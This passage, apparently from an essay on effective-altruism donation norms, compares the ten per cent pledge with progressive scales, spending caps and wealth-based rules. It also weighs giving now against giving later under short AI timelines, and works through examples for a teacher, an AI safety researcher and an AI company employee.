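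These people would probably have given a lot under any rule. The effect of a standard is harder to judge for someone who has just become rich, has no opinion about how much to give, and hears that ten per cent is normal. Without that standard they might have given 30 per cent, or one per cent, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Asking millionaires for 40 per cent would raise more than asking them for ten if more than a quarter as many agreed, but the higher request might scare off the people who have the most to give.

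### Promising on behalf of a future self

Vance thought the many students who took the pledge knew far too little about their lives in 2040 to commit themselves. Robert Wiblin, who had taken the pledge, answered that he would leave if he stopped thinking that giving ten per cent was best.

Several readers objected that a promise you can drop when you change your mind isn't a promise. One, happily married for 18 years, had never promised to love her husband forever because she only made promises she knew she could keep. She would state an intention to give ten per cent but would not pledge it. Another had wanted the pledge to bind their future self, in case a high-paying career corrupted them.

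One defender compared the pledge to arranging to meet a friend at the gym, which gets you there when you feel lazy but doesn't force you to exercise with an injury. On this interpretation, the pledge protects donors against laziness and forgetfulness but hardly at all against a change in their values, since someone who comes to care less about strangers can easily decide that giving is no longer best. People who take promises very literally could instead pledge for a fixed number of years, or just write down what they intend to do.

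### When work matters more than money

Some people can do much more good through their jobs than through their donations. Vance gives the example of a member of the US Congress, who earns $174,000 and would give $17,400 at a flat 10 per cent. Vance estimates that each member influences about $1 billion a year, so voting 0.1 per cent better would be worth about $1 million, or 57 times the donation. If giving took even a little attention away from voting, it might do more harm than good.

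A reader who did a similar calculation got about $40,000 instead of $1 million, mainly because a dollar does far less for the average American than for someone in extreme poverty. The reader also doubted that choosing a charity could reduce a politician's skill by 0.1 per cent. If two hours of work made that much difference, 700 such sessions, or 35 working weeks, would double the politician's skill.

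Busy donors can also let GiveWell or a fund choose for them, or they can enter a donor lottery. Many people contribute money to the lottery, and one randomly chosen winner decides where all of it goes, so only the winner has to do the research.

Donors can sometimes do more good by using the money to support their own work. An AI safety researcher could use $10,000 to buy 400 hours of childcare at $25 an hour. If 400 more hours of research would do more good than a $10,000 gift, the researcher should keep the money. Giving What We Can confirms in *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* that members may resign from the pledge for this kind of reason.

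People who want to change careers have a similar reason to wait. *Earning to Save* recommends that newcomers to effective altruism give about one per cent of their disposable income and save at least ten per cent of their net income until they can afford to retrain or start an organisation. This is good advice for someone who seriously plans to move into AI safety, because a year without pay costs as much as ten years of giving a tenth of one's income, but it is a weak reason for anyone else to give less.

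### Scales that rise with income

Aloyo presents his progressive principle as an amendment to MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord's. He accepts that people should give what they can without much sacrifice, but points out that giving a tenth is a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others. He imagines a surgeon who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $60,000 on essentials. After giving a tenth, she still has $210,000 to spend as she likes, while a school secretary in New York may have nothing left. If people should give whatever they can easily spare, the surgeon should give a larger share than the secretary.

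Aloyo therefore proposes that everyone give at least as much wealth, time or other resources as they can without much change to their quality of life. For example, the surgeon could give nothing from her first $50,000 after tax, 10 per cent of the next $25,000, 20 per cent of the next $75,000 and a third of the rest. She would give about $67,500 and keep $232,500. The secretary might give nothing while he is paying for childcare and student debt.

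MacAskill and his colleagues could reply that ten per cent is easier to remember and might raise more money. Aloyo isn't persuaded, though he says nobody has tested this, partly because so few people hold so much of the wealth. A billionaire who gives $1 billion gives as much as 250,000 secretaries who each give a tenth of a $40,000 salary.

Kwa wanted a scale that made sense for people such as junior AI engineers earning more than $1 million. For someone with income $Y$, the share is:

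$$1-\left(\frac{X}{Y}\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $X$ is about \$39,300, the income at which giving starts, and $\gamma$ is about 0.83, so each one per cent rise in income allows a 0.83 per cent rise in spending. Kwa picked these numbers so that a household on \$75,000 would give ten per cent and someone on \$10 million would give 60 per cent. Someone on \$1 million would give 41 per cent. Kwa admits that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and few people could work out their share without a calculator.

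Singer's scale is much lower. In *The Life You Can Save*, he suggests giving one per cent of the first $81,000 of income, five per cent of the next $59,000 and ten per cent of the next $180,000, with higher rates above that, up to 50 per cent of any income over $53 million. Someone earning $50,000 would give $500, and donors would not reach ten per cent of their total income until they earned about $500,000.

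The Life You Can Save, an organisation named after the book, offers a calculator based on this scale. It says on its *Take the Pledge* page that the amounts should have "a barely noticeable impact on your standard of living". The organisation later removed the page from its website's menus, but people could still reach it through a direct link.

One post argues that The Life You Can Save's giving scale recommends too little for people earning $40,000 to $80,000 a year. It calculates that someone earning $40,000 in New York takes home more than 95 per cent of the world's population earns, yet one per cent of that take-home pay is only 86 cents a day. It also argues that richer people would be more motivated to give ten per cent if people on modest incomes did too. Some readers replied that New York is very expensive, but another had lived in Lyon on about 36,000 a year and given away a third.

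The organisation's co-chief executive answered that its job was to get as many people as possible to give, and that asking for a lot puts some of them off. People who achieve small goals often move on to larger ones. She also expects donors to divide their money between their "head" and their "heart", and the scale covers only gifts to fight extreme poverty. For a donor who also cares about AI safety, one per cent is therefore not a recommendation for all their giving.

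Singer's own figures are another reason to ask less of middle earners. If the richer half of American taxpayers followed his scale, they would give $604 billion a year, of which only $48 billion would come from people earning less than $140,000. Asking those people for more would raise some money, but persuading the rich to give would raise far more.

### Spending caps, shares of wealth and split gifts

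The Further Pledge caps the donor's own spending. With a cap of $60,000, someone who takes home $75,000 gives $15,000, and someone who takes home $200,000 gives $140,000. The donor can raise the cap after having a child. Kwa objects that a cap removes every selfish reason to earn more. A cap therefore suits people who like their work or strongly want to give, but it could make others less likely to seek a promotion that would have let them give more.

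Singer says several people have told him they match whatever they spend on luxuries with an equal donation, so a $100 dinner costs them $200. This rule is easy on people who can't afford luxuries, but a millionaire who lives simply and keeps the rest of their money would owe nothing.

A fixed share of wealth avoids that problem. The traditional rate is 2.5 per cent a year, but if a fortune earns five per cent a year, it still grows by about 2.4 per cent after the gift, so a rich person could follow the rule for life and end up richer than they started.

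Some people don't want all their giving to depend on calculations. Someone who gives ten per cent of their income could give two per cent to causes they love, such as a local theatre, and eight per cent to the organisations they think do the most good. This is an improvement if the donor would otherwise refuse to give those organisations the whole ten per cent. But a donor who would have supported the theatre anyway, on top of the ten per cent, gives those organisations a fifth less. If everyone split their gifts this way, the number of donors would have to rise by more than 25 per cent for those organisations to gain.

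### Giving now or later

Aloyo's principle makes an exception for donors who have good reason to think they could do more good by investing the money and giving it later. For AI safety, whether waiting does more good depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. Money saved for safety research may be of little use after that, either because things have gone well or because it is too late.

Suppose savings grow at a rate $r$ each year, and there is a chance $p$ each year that powerful AI arrives and makes further gifts useless. A dollar that the donor saves for a year is then worth, in expectation:

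$$(1+r)(1-p)$$

If savings return seven per cent a year, waiting is better only if $p$, the annual chance that powerful AI arrives, is below about 6.5 per cent. At that rate, AI has an even chance of arriving within about ten years, which is also how long the savings take to double. Giving now is generally better for donors who expect powerful AI sooner than that.

If the annual chance is ten per cent, $1,000 saved for ten years is worth about $690 in expectation, compared with about $1,600 if the chance is two per cent. But the good a dollar does may also fall as richer donors enter the field, and donations from AI company staff could make this happen quickly. If it falls by five per cent a year, the $1,600 drops to about $960, so giving now is better even for someone who expects AI to take decades.

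The best reason to wait is that donors may learn more. A donor who followed Karnofsky's 2012 advice to wait for a better recipient than MIRI could later have funded safety research on deep-learning systems. Waiting makes less sense for a donor who already knows of a good organisation that lacks the money to hire.

Expecting powerful AI soon also changes the value of a lifelong pledge. Vance complained that Giving What We Can added up promised gifts until about 2060 as if nothing would change by then. If powerful AI has a ten per cent chance of arriving each year, someone who promises $10,000 a year for 35 years can expect to give only about $97,500 of the $350,000 before it arrives. That is a strong reason to give more of the total early, though the donor should still keep enough for emergencies and retirement in case they are wrong about AI.

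### A teacher, a researcher and an AI company employee

Consider three people:

- A teacher earns $50,000, takes home $40,000 and has a child and $20,000 in savings.
- A researcher at an AI safety charity earns $100,000, takes home $75,000 and has $60,000 in savings. She turned down a job that paid $200,000.
- An AI company employee earns $300,000, takes home $200,000 and owns $10 million of the company's shares.

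The table shows what each would give in a year, ignoring any tax they would save by giving:

| Rule | Teacher | Researcher | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten per cent of income | $5,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Equal sacrifice if welfare is −1/income | $2,600 | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| Kwa's scale | $1,900 | $14,200 | $85,000 |
| Singer's scale | $500 | $1,800 | $19,800 |
| Spending cap of $60,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $140,000 |
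| 2.5 per cent of wealth | $500 | $1,500 | $250,000 |

For the teacher, ten per cent is an eighth of her take-home pay, and she has only six months' pay in savings. She could reasonably give one or two per cent until her savings are larger or childcare costs less. She can give ten per cent if she wants to, but none of the arguments for a flat share shows that someone in her position must.

The researcher has given up half of what she could have earned. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, that reduces her welfare more than six times as much as giving away a tenth would. A commenter on *NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* thinks a pledge should count as fulfilled when someone accepts much lower pay at a highly effective charity. Giving What We Can disagrees, and says its own staff still donate their pledged amounts even if they left better-paid jobs.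 According to a reply in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, the pledge covers income people receive or could immediately receive in their current role, not what they might earn elsewhere.

But if her charity offers her $100,000 and she accepts only $90,000, the $10,000 does count. Waiving pay is convenient if she thinks her employer is the best recipient, and she normally pays no tax on money she never receives. *Passing Up Pay* warns that people may forget about waived pay, so she might go on supporting her employer after it has stopped being the best choice. She might also hold herself to a lower standard because she costs less. If she took the full salary and donated part of it, she would have to choose a recipient again each year.

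Whether she should give another $10,000 depends on why she is giving. If she wants to make a fair sacrifice, the pay cut is more than enough. If she wants to do as much good as possible, she should compare the gift with what the money could do for her own work. Her employer could also pay her enough to give a tenth comfortably, as Giving What We Can aims to do for its staff. But her employer's donors would then be paying for gifts to recipients they hadn't chosen.

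For the AI company employee, a tenth of her salary is only 0.3 per cent of the value of her shares. Giving 2.5 per cent of her wealth makes much more sense, and the amount would adjust with the share price, falling from $250,000 to $50,000 if the shares lost 80 per cent of their value. But $250,000 is more than her take-home pay, so she would have to sell or donate shares, which she may not be able to do until a lock-up ends.

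Even that rule may be too slow if she thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will arrive within five years. At 2.5 per cent a year, she would have given away only about 12 per cent of her shares by then. In that case, she should give much more as soon as she can sell and has found organisations that can use the money well. A gift of $3 million would leave her with $7 million, or 140 years of the teacher's salary.
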